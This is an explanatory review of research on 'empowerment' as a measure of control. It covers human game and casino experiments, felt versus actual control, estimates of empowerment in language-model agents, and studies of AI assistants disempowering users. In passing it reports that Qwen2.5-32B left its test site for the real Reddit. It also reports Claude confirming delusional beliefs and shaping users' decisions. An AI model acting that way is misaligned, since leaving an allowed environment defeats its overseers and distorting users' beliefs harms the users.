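The most serious rival explanation is that players simply try combinations they expect to work. A combination that fails produces nothing and so has no empowerment, so someone who only wanted to succeed would also appear to seek it. The researchers therefore compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures, using the game's actual rules instead of the neural networks. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. This is clearly above zero with so much data, but it suggests that most of the apparent preference for empowerment was a preference for success.

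People's decisions to stop playing provide separate evidence. Players were more likely to continue when they had recently made elements with many uses, and less likely to continue when they had recently made many successful combinations. The second result is hard to explain if players wanted only success.

### The same rules with nonsense names

In a further experiment, Brändle and colleagues built two simpler games with identical rules. *Tiny Alchemy* had ordinary names and pictures, and *Tiny Pixels* had nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The 97 people who played *Tiny Alchemy* showed a preference (0.30) for combinations with high empowerment values and found an average of 89 elements. The 98 who played *Tiny Pixels* showed no such preference (−0.05) and found an average of 28.

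Every element had the same number of uses in both games. Only the players' ability to guess those uses differed, so people choose by the empowerment they expect rather than the empowerment a situation actually has. A researcher who calculated scores from the true rules would have wrongly predicted that preferences would be as strong in *Tiny Pixels* as in the other game. The panel of unlabelled buttons posed the same problem.

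Prudence is a possible explanation here too. The researchers paid players ten cents for each new element in the two experimental games, so an element with 83 uses was worth more money than an element with one. Nobody paid the players of the original game, but its goal is to find elements, and players who want to find many will want those that lead to others. Players may also have set themselves particular targets. Brändle and colleagues point out that someone trying to make a solar cell would explore differently from someone trying to make chicken soup, but they haven't tested that explanation.

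### Wanting control and having it

Choices are good evidence for some claims about empowerment. They can show that people notice how much their actions would affect what happens, and that they care about it for one reason or another. They can also help researchers decide between formulas. For instance, offering people the two devices with the light would show whether they choose by the change in probability or by the number of bits.

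But preferring a situation doesn't show that people would have more control in it. In the robot game, most players preferred the levels with the lower score because they were more challenging. Even people who want control may use a poor indicator of it. In *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control*, Penton, Wang and colleagues (2018) asked 56 people to press four keys as randomly as possible. Each key had a different chance of making a white dot appear, and in some blocks dots also appeared without a key press. How often people chose a key depended on its chance of producing a dot. How quickly they responded was affected by contingency, which also accounts for the dots that appear anyway. Penton and colleagues explain that contingency is the better guide to whether an action makes a difference. For example, someone who claps in a rainstorm is always hit by a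 raindrop, but would have been hit without clapping.

We also can't tell from people's choices how much control they feel. Liljeholm found that people who reported more unusual experiences and beliefs, a trait called positive schizotypy, were less likely to choose the rooms that offered the most control (a correlation of −0.28). The proposed explanation was that these people feel in control even when they aren't, so they see less difference between the rooms. *Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) cites later research suggesting that the trait goes with a reduced sense of agency. The choices fit either account, and none of the casino studies asked people how much control they felt.

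Giovanni and Liljeholm's experiment gives the clearest evidence that wanting control and using it can occur separately. They gave the casino task to 133 people who had used stimulants, opioids, sedatives or alcohol. People who had stopped for at least three months preferred rooms where they could affect the outcome. People who were still using or had stopped within the past month showed no such preference, and the difference was clearest for stimulants.

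Once in a room that offered control, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they earned relative to the best possible play. Drug use was self-reported, and a real difference in earnings may have been too small to detect. The study also does not show whether giving up drugs increases the desire for control or whether people who value control find it easier to give up drugs. Still, current users' earnings give no sign that the rooms offered them less control, though their choices alone would have suggested it.

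## Does a higher empowerment score mean that more goals can be reached?

A higher empowerment score means that more goals can be reached if every outcome is equally likely to be the goal and the person is good at finding the right actions. Empowerment depends on how many different outcomes someone can bring about, and having more helps if any of them might be what the person wants. But people want some outcomes far more often than others, and a score can be high because of outcomes that nobody cares about. In studies of language models and of people playing a video game, scores usually rose with success, though differences in skill could explain much of that.

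### When any outcome might be the goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their theory, a goal assigns a reward to each state, and an agent's power is roughly the reward it would earn on average, over many possible goals, if it always acted optimally. Suppose each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck with one outcome earns 0.5 on average. An agent that can pick any of n outcomes and stay there earns the largest of n random numbers, which averages

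n / (n + 1)

The average reward is 0.67 for two outcomes and 0.94 for sixteen. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it ranks these situations in the same order, but going from 1 bit to 4 bits raises the average reward by less than half.

Real people don't act optimally. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore considers a person who makes mistakes, and relates the person's average reward to policy-based empowerment. The main theorem is an inequality:

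√E ≤ (β / e) × J

E is policy-based empowerment in nats, summed over time. J is the person's average reward over all possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is the constant 2.718. β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, assuming the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected reward). If one action has an expected reward of 1 and the other 0, someone with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and someone with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

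Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum average reward. When β = 5 and E is 1 nat, the average reward must be at least 0.54. A higher score raises this minimum, but the actual reward can be anywhere above it, so the theorem doesn't imply that the situation with the higher score is better.

The theorem also assumes that goals are spread evenly, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely. It assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that the horizon is long enough.

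The proof considers a state far in the future. Over a long enough horizon, a single action has no direct effect on where the person ends up, because their later habits determine that, and those habits depend on their goal. The action therefore helps predict the distant state only by indicating the goal, so the person's actions carry no more information about the distant state than about the goal.

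The second half of the proof limits how much a person's actions can reveal about their goal. Actions reveal a goal only if the person acts differently for different goals, and a person who chooses imperfectly does so only when it affects their reward. If someone has k actions worth between 0 and 1, the entropy of their choice is at least log k − (β/e)². The entropy of a choice among k actions is at most log k nats, so the choice can carry at most (β/e)² nats of information about the goal. The proof then tightens this limit to (βJ/e)², which gives the theorem.

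The first half of the theorem fails if a choice can't be undone. For example, someone might have to go through one of two doors that lock behind them. With β = 1, they choose almost at random, but the choice permanently determines where they are, so it carries 0.69 nats of information. The theorem implies an average reward of about 2.3, but the maximum is 1.

If every choice can be undone, the guarantee becomes weak instead. The total reward is capped at 1 however long the horizon is, so on a longer horizon each action makes less difference to the total, and a person with a given β behaves more like someone acting at random. Their empowerment score and the guaranteed reward both fall towards 0. The theorem gives a reason to look for a link between empowerment and reward, but it can't be used to convert one into the other.

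### Sixteen lamp patterns and a door

The assumption about goals matters most in practice. Suppose one room has a door that a person can't open and four lamps that they can switch on and off in 16 patterns, so its empowerment is 4 bits. A second room has only a switch that opens or shuts the door, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If 90% of the person's goals need the door open and the other 10% are lamp patterns, the first room scores 10% on an assigned-goal test and the second scores 90%.

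The person can reach more of their goals in the lamp room only if fewer than half of those goals need the door open. If the 16 patterns and the open door were 17 equally likely goals, the person would reach 94% of them in the lamp room and 6% in the other room. Adding lamps raises the empowerment score but doesn't change the one-half threshold. With 20 lamps, the room has over a million patterns and an empowerment of 20 bits, but someone who needs the door open for 90% of their goals can still reach only 10% of them.

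People often pursue goals that leave them with fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. The parents value the child more than the options they lost.

The same paper notes that when goals aren't spread evenly, its theorem needs a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want. The correction would put the two rooms in the right order, but it requires knowing, at least roughly, what people want, and much of empowerment's appeal was that it avoided this. Turner and colleagues point out that their goal-based measure of power also depends on which goals one considers likely, and if the only reward is in a dead end, the dead end has the most power. Empowerment also rests on an assumption about goals, namely that all distinguishable outcomes count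 equally.

### Looking further ahead

One step may be too short a horizon for judging a door, because a door is useful for what lies beyond it. Suppose it leads onto an open grid like the one in the original empowerment research, where a person can reach 25 squares in three steps. Opening the door and taking three steps gives at least 4.6 bits, which is more than the lamp room's 4. With 100 steps outside, the figure is 14.3 bits. The longer horizon gives the right ranking without anyone having to say what the person wants.

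Looking further ahead works when the door leads to many further states and the observation includes them, but not when the door leads to a bathroom. The person can then be in either room with the door open or shut, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits, however far ahead one looks. The lamp room still scores higher, although nearly everyone who spends a day there will need the door.

A longer horizon can also make the score more misleading. If the locked room has a typewriter instead of lamps, each key press adds one of 26 letters to the page. A thousand presses can produce any text of that length, which gives an empowerment of 4,700 bits. Someone who walks freely across the grid for a thousand steps can reach about two million squares, which gives only 20.9 bits. The locked room with the typewriter therefore scores far higher than the freedom to leave, and the gap grows with every step.

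Turner and colleagues also point out that in some environments the score alternates forever between one value after an even number of steps and another after an odd number, so there is no long-run value to compare. Policy-based empowerment avoids this because it uses a random later moment instead of a fixed one.

The other problem is that empowerment considers only the final observation. Suppose a traveller can reach two towns on Saturday and two others on Sunday. On one rail network, each Saturday town has a train to only one Sunday town, a different one in each case. On another, each Saturday town has trains to both Sunday towns. On either network, empowerment is 1 bit for Saturday and 1 bit for Sunday. But a traveller who wants to visit a particular town each day can do so for every pair of towns on the second network, and for only half of the pairs on the first. Counting whole routes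 would give 1 bit for the first network and 2 bits for the second, and Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could be adjusted in a similar way.

### Language models at work

These examples show that the score and the share of reachable goals don't always rise together, but they don't show how often the two diverge. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) compared them in language models that played text games, browsed websites and handled customer requests.

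Their method estimates policy-based empowerment from records of what an agent read and did. For each moment in a record, it takes the current observation, the action and a randomly chosen later observation. A pretrained model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. The method then trains two predictors to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys. One predictor has only the current observation to go on, and the other has the action as well. The difference between their scores approximates

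log [ p(later observation | current observation, action) / p(later observation | current observation) ]

and its average over the records is the estimate. If knowing the action doesn't help to predict what comes later, the estimate is about 0.

Song and colleagues checked the method on two games simple enough to calculate the same quantity by counting. In one, the agent moves around a small grid with boxes in the way, and in the other it solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlations between the estimates and the counted values were 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the cases in the same order.) The researchers then had a language model reword the observations. Counting treated each wording as a new state and was typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid, compared with 0.05 bits for the new method.

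Agreement with direct counting shows that the method estimates policy-based empowerment well, but this quantity may still reflect more than what an action causes. On the grid, the observations include the positions of the agent and the boxes but not the goal. An agent heading for the far right corner will probably move right on this step and on later ones, so its current move predicts its later position partly because both depend on its goal. The theorem's proof relies on the same effect. An agent that pursues its goals consistently will therefore tend both to score higher and to reach those goals.

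In the games, the score and the reward rose and fell together across different models, prompts and amounts of memory. The web browsing results were more mixed. These tests used four models on copies of four kinds of website, with a larger reward when a model finished a task in fewer steps. On three of the sites, the rank correlation between score and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each figure is based on only four models. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, and across all 16 combinations of model and site the correlation was 0.39.

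The share of tasks completed, regardless of speed, is closer to an assigned-goal test. The table lists this share for three of the models, after their empowerment scores.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
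| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment score on every site, and it completed more tasks than GPT-4o-mini on three of them. But o3 completed the most tasks on two sites despite scoring far below GPT-4o, and GPT-4o completed the fewest on the shopping site. Each model attempted between 105 and 187 tasks per site, so several of these differences are only a few tasks and could be due to chance. Still, the model with the higher score often did not complete more tasks.

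Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks were hard because the models could reach the right pages but then had to reason about prices, which a measure of reachable states doesn't capture. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a surprisingly high score on the Reddit tasks because it left the test site in 40% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit. It reached many states there, but none that helped with the task.

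The method failed even more clearly in the customer service tests, where three sizes of Qwen2.5 handled requests to an airline and a shop by calling software tools. With the airline, larger models had higher empowerment scores (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74) and earned more reward. In the shop, where the models completed only 3 to 7% of the tasks, smaller models had higher scores. They invented invalid commands and got many different error messages. Since the messages depended on the commands, the method counted them as influence, much as it would count lamp patterns.

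In another test, something like the door did get a higher score. The researchers changed the shop administration site so that a model first had to find a username and password and log in. Typing valid details had an average score of 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones −0.09 bits, although logging in earned no reward by itself. (An estimate of mutual information can be negative, even though the true value can't.) Logging in gives access to many more pages, and a longer horizon should help in such cases.

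All of these agents were language models, and the researchers or other language models wrote their tasks. The study doesn't test how much control people have.

### Children and adults in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues did calculate empowerment for people. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Players can collect wood, make tools, fight zombies and grow food, but the researchers showed them only what the buttons did and gave them no goals. The researchers measured success by the share of the game's achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, that a player unlocked.

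Among both adults and children, players who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher empowerment scores and to visit a wider variety of states. The average amount of new information players gained from what they tried had no such relationship with achievements, perhaps because players can gain a lot of it by trying actions that do nothing.

The study also included AI agents, but the researchers tested the correlations only in people, so the results don't show that the relationship exists only in humans. The agents' averages suggest that it is weaker in agents. An agent trained to seek new situations had about the same empowerment as one trained to stay alive and unlock achievements, but the second did better on most measures of exploration.

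The human result is less informative than it looks because the empowerment score and the measure of success partly depend on the same events. Lidayan and colleagues estimated one-step channel capacity for each state from the player's own record, then added up these capacities across all states. A state consisted of what the player was facing, what they were carrying and any improvement in their health or supplies. Someone who makes a pickaxe and uses it to mine stone unlocks achievements and also enters new states, each of which can add to the score.

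The calculation strengthens this effect by assuming that an action the player never tried in a state is equally likely to lead to any state. Suppose a player enters a new state, presses one button, and nothing happens. The formula then compares one action with a known outcome to others with random outcomes, and these are easy to tell apart. With 100 possible states, this gives a capacity of 0.96 bits, even though the button had no effect. Taken literally, the procedure gives players higher scores for trying something in more states, whether or not they could control what happened.

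### Skill as a common cause

Skill could produce much of the correlation in both studies. A good player unlocks more achievements and enters more states, even if the game offers everyone the same possibilities. In Lidayan and colleagues' study, 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft, which is similar to Crafter, so some of them already knew that they would need wood for a table and a table for tools. Playing time also matters, because empowerment kept rising as people played. Some children stopped early, so those who played longer had more chances to raise both their empowerment score and their number of achievements.

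The language models provide more direct evidence, because researchers can change a model's ability without changing its environment. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too. The rules of the games hadn't changed, so the channel capacity was the same, but the models had become worse at using it.

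Song and colleagues welcome this because they want a measure of how capable an agent is, and such a measure should respond to skill. When they made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, the agents' rewards fell, and so did their policy-based empowerment as a share of the theoretical maximum. Adding objects changes the surroundings, but the share still depends on how well the agents cope with them, and the researchers expect that people who understood the rules would be less affected.

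An assistant trained to raise a person's empowerment score would change the person's surroundings and leave their skill much the same. To predict its effect, researchers would need to know whether the same person reaches more goals in surroundings with a higher score. They can't learn this by comparing skilled players with unskilled ones.

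## When does felt control differ from effective control?

When things go well for reasons other than their own actions, people can feel more control than they have. They can also feel less than they have when a device responds late to their input. An experiment with a moving dot suggests both effects. It also poses a problem for empowerment, because people's ratings of control rose while the empowerment score fell.

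### Help that almost nobody noticed

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students steer a dot that moved across a screen at constant speed. Each tap of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, and the task was to get it into a square in one corner as quickly as possible. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds (ms) after a key press, and the delay stayed the same throughout a trial.

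On half of the trials, the computer also helped. Whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. The researchers told the students that the dot might sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but didn't mention the help. After each trial, the students rated from 1 to 9 how much the dot had been under their control.

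At delays of 400 and 700 ms, the students reached the square sooner with help and rated their control higher. At 100 ms, the help made no significant difference to either. Yet the computer was ignoring 32% of their key presses at 100 ms, 44% at 400 ms and 50% at 700 ms. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the square.

Empowerment, by contrast, falls when the computer ignores wrong turns. Suppose the person can press left, press right or press nothing, and the observation is the dot's direction after the delay. If the computer obeys every command, there are three possible outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it ignores the wrong turn, pressing that key has the same result as pressing nothing, which leaves two outcomes and 1 bit. When the dot is heading straight for the square, either turn would lead away from it, so the computer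 ignores both keys and empowerment is 0.

The delays are also a problem for the score. As with the car on the phone, a fixed delay doesn't lower the score if the horizon is long enough, but the students' ratings fell with each increase in delay. The students also did worse when the dot was slow to respond, but this doesn't fully explain the ratings. With help and a 400 ms delay, they performed at least about as well as without help at 100 ms, but reported less control.

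### Judging control by results

Wen and colleagues think the students inferred that they had control from their success. Controlling the dot should let them get it into the square, so when they got it there, they concluded that they had controlled it. The researchers call this goal-directed inference. They expect it to matter most during continuous steering, when people find it hard to match each key press with its effect, especially when the effects are delayed.

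They tested the idea with a path analysis, which divides the effect of one variable on another into direct and indirect routes. The help raised ratings only by improving performance (a standardised effect of 0.13, against a direct effect of 0.00). Delay lowered ratings both directly (−0.25) and by worsening performance (−0.11). These figures don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that performance is more important than the association between action and feedback, because the two effects through performance add up to 0.24, ignoring their signs, and the direct effect of delay is 0.25.

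The 100 ms trials show that people can lose nearly a third of their commands without feeling any less in control, but the reason is unclear. Wen and colleagues take the result to mean that people rely less on success when they can easily see what each key press does. However, the help barely improved performance at that delay, so people who always judged control by results would have given the same ratings.

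The computer ignored only mistakes, which probably mattered. If someone presses the wrong key and the dot keeps moving towards the square, it goes where the person wanted, though not where the key would have sent it. The students may have been rating how well the dot's movement matched their intentions, in which case they didn't need to infer anything from reaching the square. The researchers didn't ask them why they felt more in control.

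Obvious help can reduce felt control even when it improves performance. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier experiments by Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene in which people moved a cursor to catch falling Xs and avoid Os. In some games, Xs could also disappear without the player catching them. Players realised that this improved their performance, but they reported less control than in games where they had to catch every X themselves. Success seems to raise felt control mostly when people can take credit for it.

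Inferring control from results is often reasonable, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, worked out how a rational person would do it. In their experiment, 103 people repeatedly chose between two options alongside a learning program that they believed was another participant. In each round, only one player's choice determined whether both won or lost, and control switched every 20 to 30 rounds. Whoever had control won 80% of the time with one option and 20% with the other. Participants' empowerment over the result was therefore 0.28 bits when they had control and 0 when the program did.

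Every two or three rounds, the participants said who had caused the result. Let L₁ be the probability of the observed result given the participant's own choice, if the participant has control, and let L₂ be its probability given the partner's choice, if the partner does. If p is the participant's earlier estimate of the probability of having control, the new estimate should be

L₁ p / [L₁ p + L₂ (1 − p)]

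Suppose the participant picks an option that wins 80% of the time if they have control, the partner picks one that wins 20% of the time if the partner has control, and the result is a win. If the participant initially thought there was a 50% chance that they had control, they should now be 80% sure that they did. But if the partner's option would also have won 80% of the time, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the win was equally likely either way.

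The participants were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model of this kind fitted their answers better than models that left out the partner's choices, but the participants gave their own influence too much weight after a win and too little after a loss. They claimed control roughly 24 percentage points more often after wins than after losses. Those with a stronger bias after wins were also more likely to claim control when the partner had it (a correlation of 0.39).

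### A light that comes on anyway

An illusion of control is the belief that one controls something uncontrollable. The classic evidence comes from the 1979 experiments by Alloy and Abramson. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (2012) describes the version in which students had no control. In each round they could press a button or not, and a light came on in some rounds regardless of their choice. Afterwards, students who weren't depressed said they had some control over the light, while mildly depressed students were better at recognising that they had none.

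In this task, pressing the button makes no difference to the light, so the contingency and the empowerment over the light are both exactly 0. The two measures can differ in how much control they attribute to a device, as they did for the lights described earlier, but for one button and one light they are always 0 in the same cases.

When a light comes on regardless of what people do, they rate their control over it higher if it comes on in 75% of rounds than if it rarely comes on, according to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* (2015). Empowerment is 0 in both cases. A light that comes on 75% of the time is also as unpredictable as one that comes on 25% of the time, since both have an entropy of 0.81 bits. The two differ only in how often people get the event they were trying to produce.

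Some participants may have seen a connection between pressing and the light that arose by chance, but this can't explain why people feel more in control when the light comes on more often. In a 2022 replication that Tech Explorist describes, people played 40 rounds. Someone who presses in half of them will typically find that the light comes on about 14 percentage points more or less often when they press. These chance differences are just as large for the 25% light as for the 75% light, and they are as likely to make pressing seem harmful as helpful.

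A more promising explanation is that people notice coincidences. If the light comes on 75% of the time, someone who presses in 80% of rounds sees a press and a light together in 60% of all rounds, while someone who presses in 40% sees them together in only 30%. The frequent presser also has only eight rounds out of 40 to see what happens without a press. *Illusions of causality* (2015) suggests that depressed people may seem more realistic because they act less often and so see fewer coincidences.

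It is doubtful that depressed people are more realistic. Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive realism*, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found only a small overall effect. On average, both groups were too optimistic, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports no difference between depressed and non-depressed people, but a clear illusion of control in both.

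The 2022 replication by Amelia Dev and colleagues found no such difference in either 246 online workers or 134 students, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that Dev's team had repeated only one of the four original experiments, the second, which had the least robust findings.

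The illusion of control matters more for empowerment than the claim about depression does, and it has held up better. It also occurs outside the laboratory. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* (2018) reports an experiment with a phone app that people used in their daily lives. Nothing they did affected when the app made a sound, but those without signs of depression still thought they had some control over the sound.

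### What people get right

Despite these errors, people's sense of control usually responds to the effects of their actions. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* notes that ratings of control follow quite subtle changes in contingency. In the dot experiment, delay lowered ratings both directly and by making people less successful.

Sidarus and colleagues compared the two influences by having 23 students play the game with falling letters for 30 seconds at a time, then rate their control and their performance from 0 to 100. In some games the cursor drifted away from where the mouse should have put it. This lowered performance ratings by 33 points and control ratings by 50. After the researchers adjusted for the performance ratings, the distortion still lowered control ratings by about 34 points. When they instead made the letters harder to see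 and left the cursor alone, control ratings fell by only 6 points.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the link between choices and results also strongly affected whether participants claimed control. The odds that they would claim it were more than four times higher if their own choices had matched the wins and losses over the last two rounds, and about one sixth as high if their partner's choices had matched.

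Believing they have control may also help people use it. In blocks where participants were in control, they chose the better option about 13 percentage points more often after saying they were in control than after saying the partner was. This doesn't prove that the belief improved their choices, because participants who had already worked out which option was better would also have found it easier to tell that their choices mattered.

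People don't have to wait for evidence about their control, because they can go looking for it. Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, studied 67 people who played simple games alongside a fictitious partner. After each round they saw a single result, which combined the two performances:

result = own performance × control + partner's performance × (1 − control)

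Here control is the share of the result that depends on the participant. A participant can't work out this share from one result, since a good result might be due to either player. But if they fail on purpose, their own performance drops to zero and only the partner's contribution remains. Suppose someone normally scores 80, and the joint result is 56 when they try and 40 when they fail deliberately. The difference of 16, divided by 80, is 0.2, so they control 20% of the result.

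When people didn't know their share of control, they failed on purpose in 29% of rounds in the brain-scanned group and 25% in the online group. When they played alone and had nothing to find out, they did so in 4% and 2%. Their estimates of control became more accurate after deliberate failures. They also raised their estimates when trying gave very different results from failing, and they took their own ability into account, as the formula requires.

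This resembles how researchers define the channel in empowerment, by setting the action independently and observing what changes. But the participants were estimating a share of influence, not a number of bits. If the partner's performance is steady, trying and deliberately failing produce two distinguishable results whether the participant controls 20% of the outcome or 80%, so empowerment over those two options is 1 bit in both cases.

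Deliberate failure may also be less common outside experiments. The researchers paid participants a bonus for accurate ratings, which gave them a reason to fail a game on purpose to learn something. Even so, only 36 of the 69 online participants produced enough usable deliberate failures for the analysis. At work, where mistakes have worse consequences, people have more reason not to test their assumptions about control.

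### People who rely on AI assistants

A person who asks an AI assistant for advice may find it particularly hard to judge their own influence, because the assistant can affect what they believe and want as well as what they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

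This definition is nearly independent of empowerment in the technical sense. It concerns what happens to people within their circumstances, not how many options those circumstances offer. Sharma and colleagues accept that even a prisoner could be situationally empowered. By contrast, they describe someone who asks an AI system to write a public comment about a plan to clear a forest, then sends it although it misstates their position. That person could still have written and sent a different comment, so they lost none of the options that empowerment measures.

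Since the researchers couldn't observe people's values directly, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. An AI system classified the conversations at four levels, from none to severe. Severe cases included Claude confirming delusional beliefs, users systematically handing over their moral judgements, and users leaving many of their decisions to Claude. Anthropic reports that severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, with rates between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind.

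Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The classifications are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's judgement, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message drafted by Claude and regretting it at once. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell Claude.

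The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for every kind of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly by construction, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases. But the share was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which people can't regret unless they notice the mistake.

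The ratings show that people can like conversations that put their judgement at risk, but they don't show that those people felt in control. Many of these users had asked to be told what to do, and someone can be pleased with clear instructions without feeling in charge. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have rated a more cautious answer.

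Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, came closer to asking about that feeling. In 2025, they interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day, mostly in their homes and offices. People most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives, which is much broader than the sense of agency. Some said they could finish tasks faster, while others felt they could think more clearly or deal better with other people. Fewer felt more able to navigate institutions.

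These gains mattered more to them than the chatbots' mistakes. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt chatbots had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Others had mixed feelings, including a man who caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was losing his mental agility.

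Some participants could point to results, such as higher pay or a repaired door. But the study didn't independently measure what they could do with and without AI, and Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory. They chose heavy users, so the sample probably includes few people who tried chatbots and found them useless. The interviews also took place before AI agents were widely used, so most participants were chatting with an assistant that couldn't do much on its own.

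Beacock and colleagues found the largest perceived gains among people whose lives were unpredictable and who had little support. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment, and more signs of actual harm, among vulnerable users, a similar group. One woman in Beacock and colleagues' interviews credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired, and felt far more capable as a result. Yet a conversation in which an assistant called a user's partner abusive and told the user to leave could count as potentially disempowering in Sharma and colleagues' data.

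Both descriptions might be fair, since the woman may have been right about her partner, but neither an interview nor a transcript can establish whether she was. The two studies also involved different people and mostly different chatbots, so they don't show that the people who feel most empowered are usually the ones being harmed.

### Is the score wrong, or the feeling?

When the score differs from how much control people feel, an assigned-goal test can help to show which is wrong. Someone asked to get the uncontrollable light on in half of the rounds and keep it off in the other half would succeed 50% of the time whether or not they touched the button, as with the jammed window. The score of 0 is therefore correct, and people who report some control over the light are mistaken.

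With the distorted cursor, the score can be wrong. Sidarus and colleagues moved the cursor according to the formula

Δx′ = Δx + σ sin(2πt / 2.4)

where Δx is the movement of the mouse, Δx′ is the movement of the cursor, σ is the strength of the distortion and t is the time in seconds. The distortion is a regular wave that repeats every 2.4 seconds. A player who knew it exactly could cancel it by moving the mouse the other way, so a score calculated from the game's code would be the same with or without the wave, except near the ends of the track. Real players didn't know the wave. They did much worse when it was present, and their ratings of control correctly reflected that. A score based on what the players knew would have fallen as well.

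The dot case is harder to judge. A critic of the score could point out that all the students wanted to reach the square and that the help got them there sooner. They lost only the ability to steer away from it, which they had been doing by mistake. On this view, the extra 0.58 bits were useless or even harmful, and the students were right to feel more in control.

A defender of the score could reply that people change their minds. A student who decided to head for a different corner would have found that the dot kept failing to respond to the keys. The help worked because the computer knew the students' goal and they had no other. For that goal, their feeling of control was a good guide to the control they had. But if control means being able to reach any goal a person might adopt, they had probably lost some of it without noticing.

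The defender has the better argument about what the ratings can show. People discover that an option is missing only when they try to use it, and the students had no reason to deliberately steer away from the square. An assistant could similarly remove options that its user doesn't currently want, and the user might feel more in control because everything was going well. High ratings would then be weak evidence that the user could still do something else.

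The conversations with Claude raise the possibility that the empowerment score and people's sense of control are both wrong. Nobody has calculated empowerment for those users, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Someone deciding whether to leave their partner can stay or go, so their empowerment is 1 bit. If an assistant falsely persuades them that the partner is manipulative, they still have both options and the score doesn't change. They may feel more sure of themselves than before, but they are less able to steer their life towards what they value. Researchers could not detect this loss by checking whether the score matches people's reports, even if the two agreed closely.

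## What have user studies of empowerment-based assistants shown?

In small studies, people have performed better with assistants inspired by empowerment, or liked them more, than with the alternatives. Players of a landing game succeeded about twice as often with one such assistant, and 14 of 18 programmers said they would enjoy using another more than the alternative. It is less clear that the assistants gave people more control, because neither study reported an empowerment score for each user, and both assistants learned from quantities that differ considerably from channel capacity.

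### Landing a spacecraft

*Lunar Lander* is a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, whose position varies at random. In *AvE*, Yuqing Du and colleagues tested two computer copilots for this game. Each copilot could see the player's last 20 commands but not the flags, and could replace the player's commands with its own.

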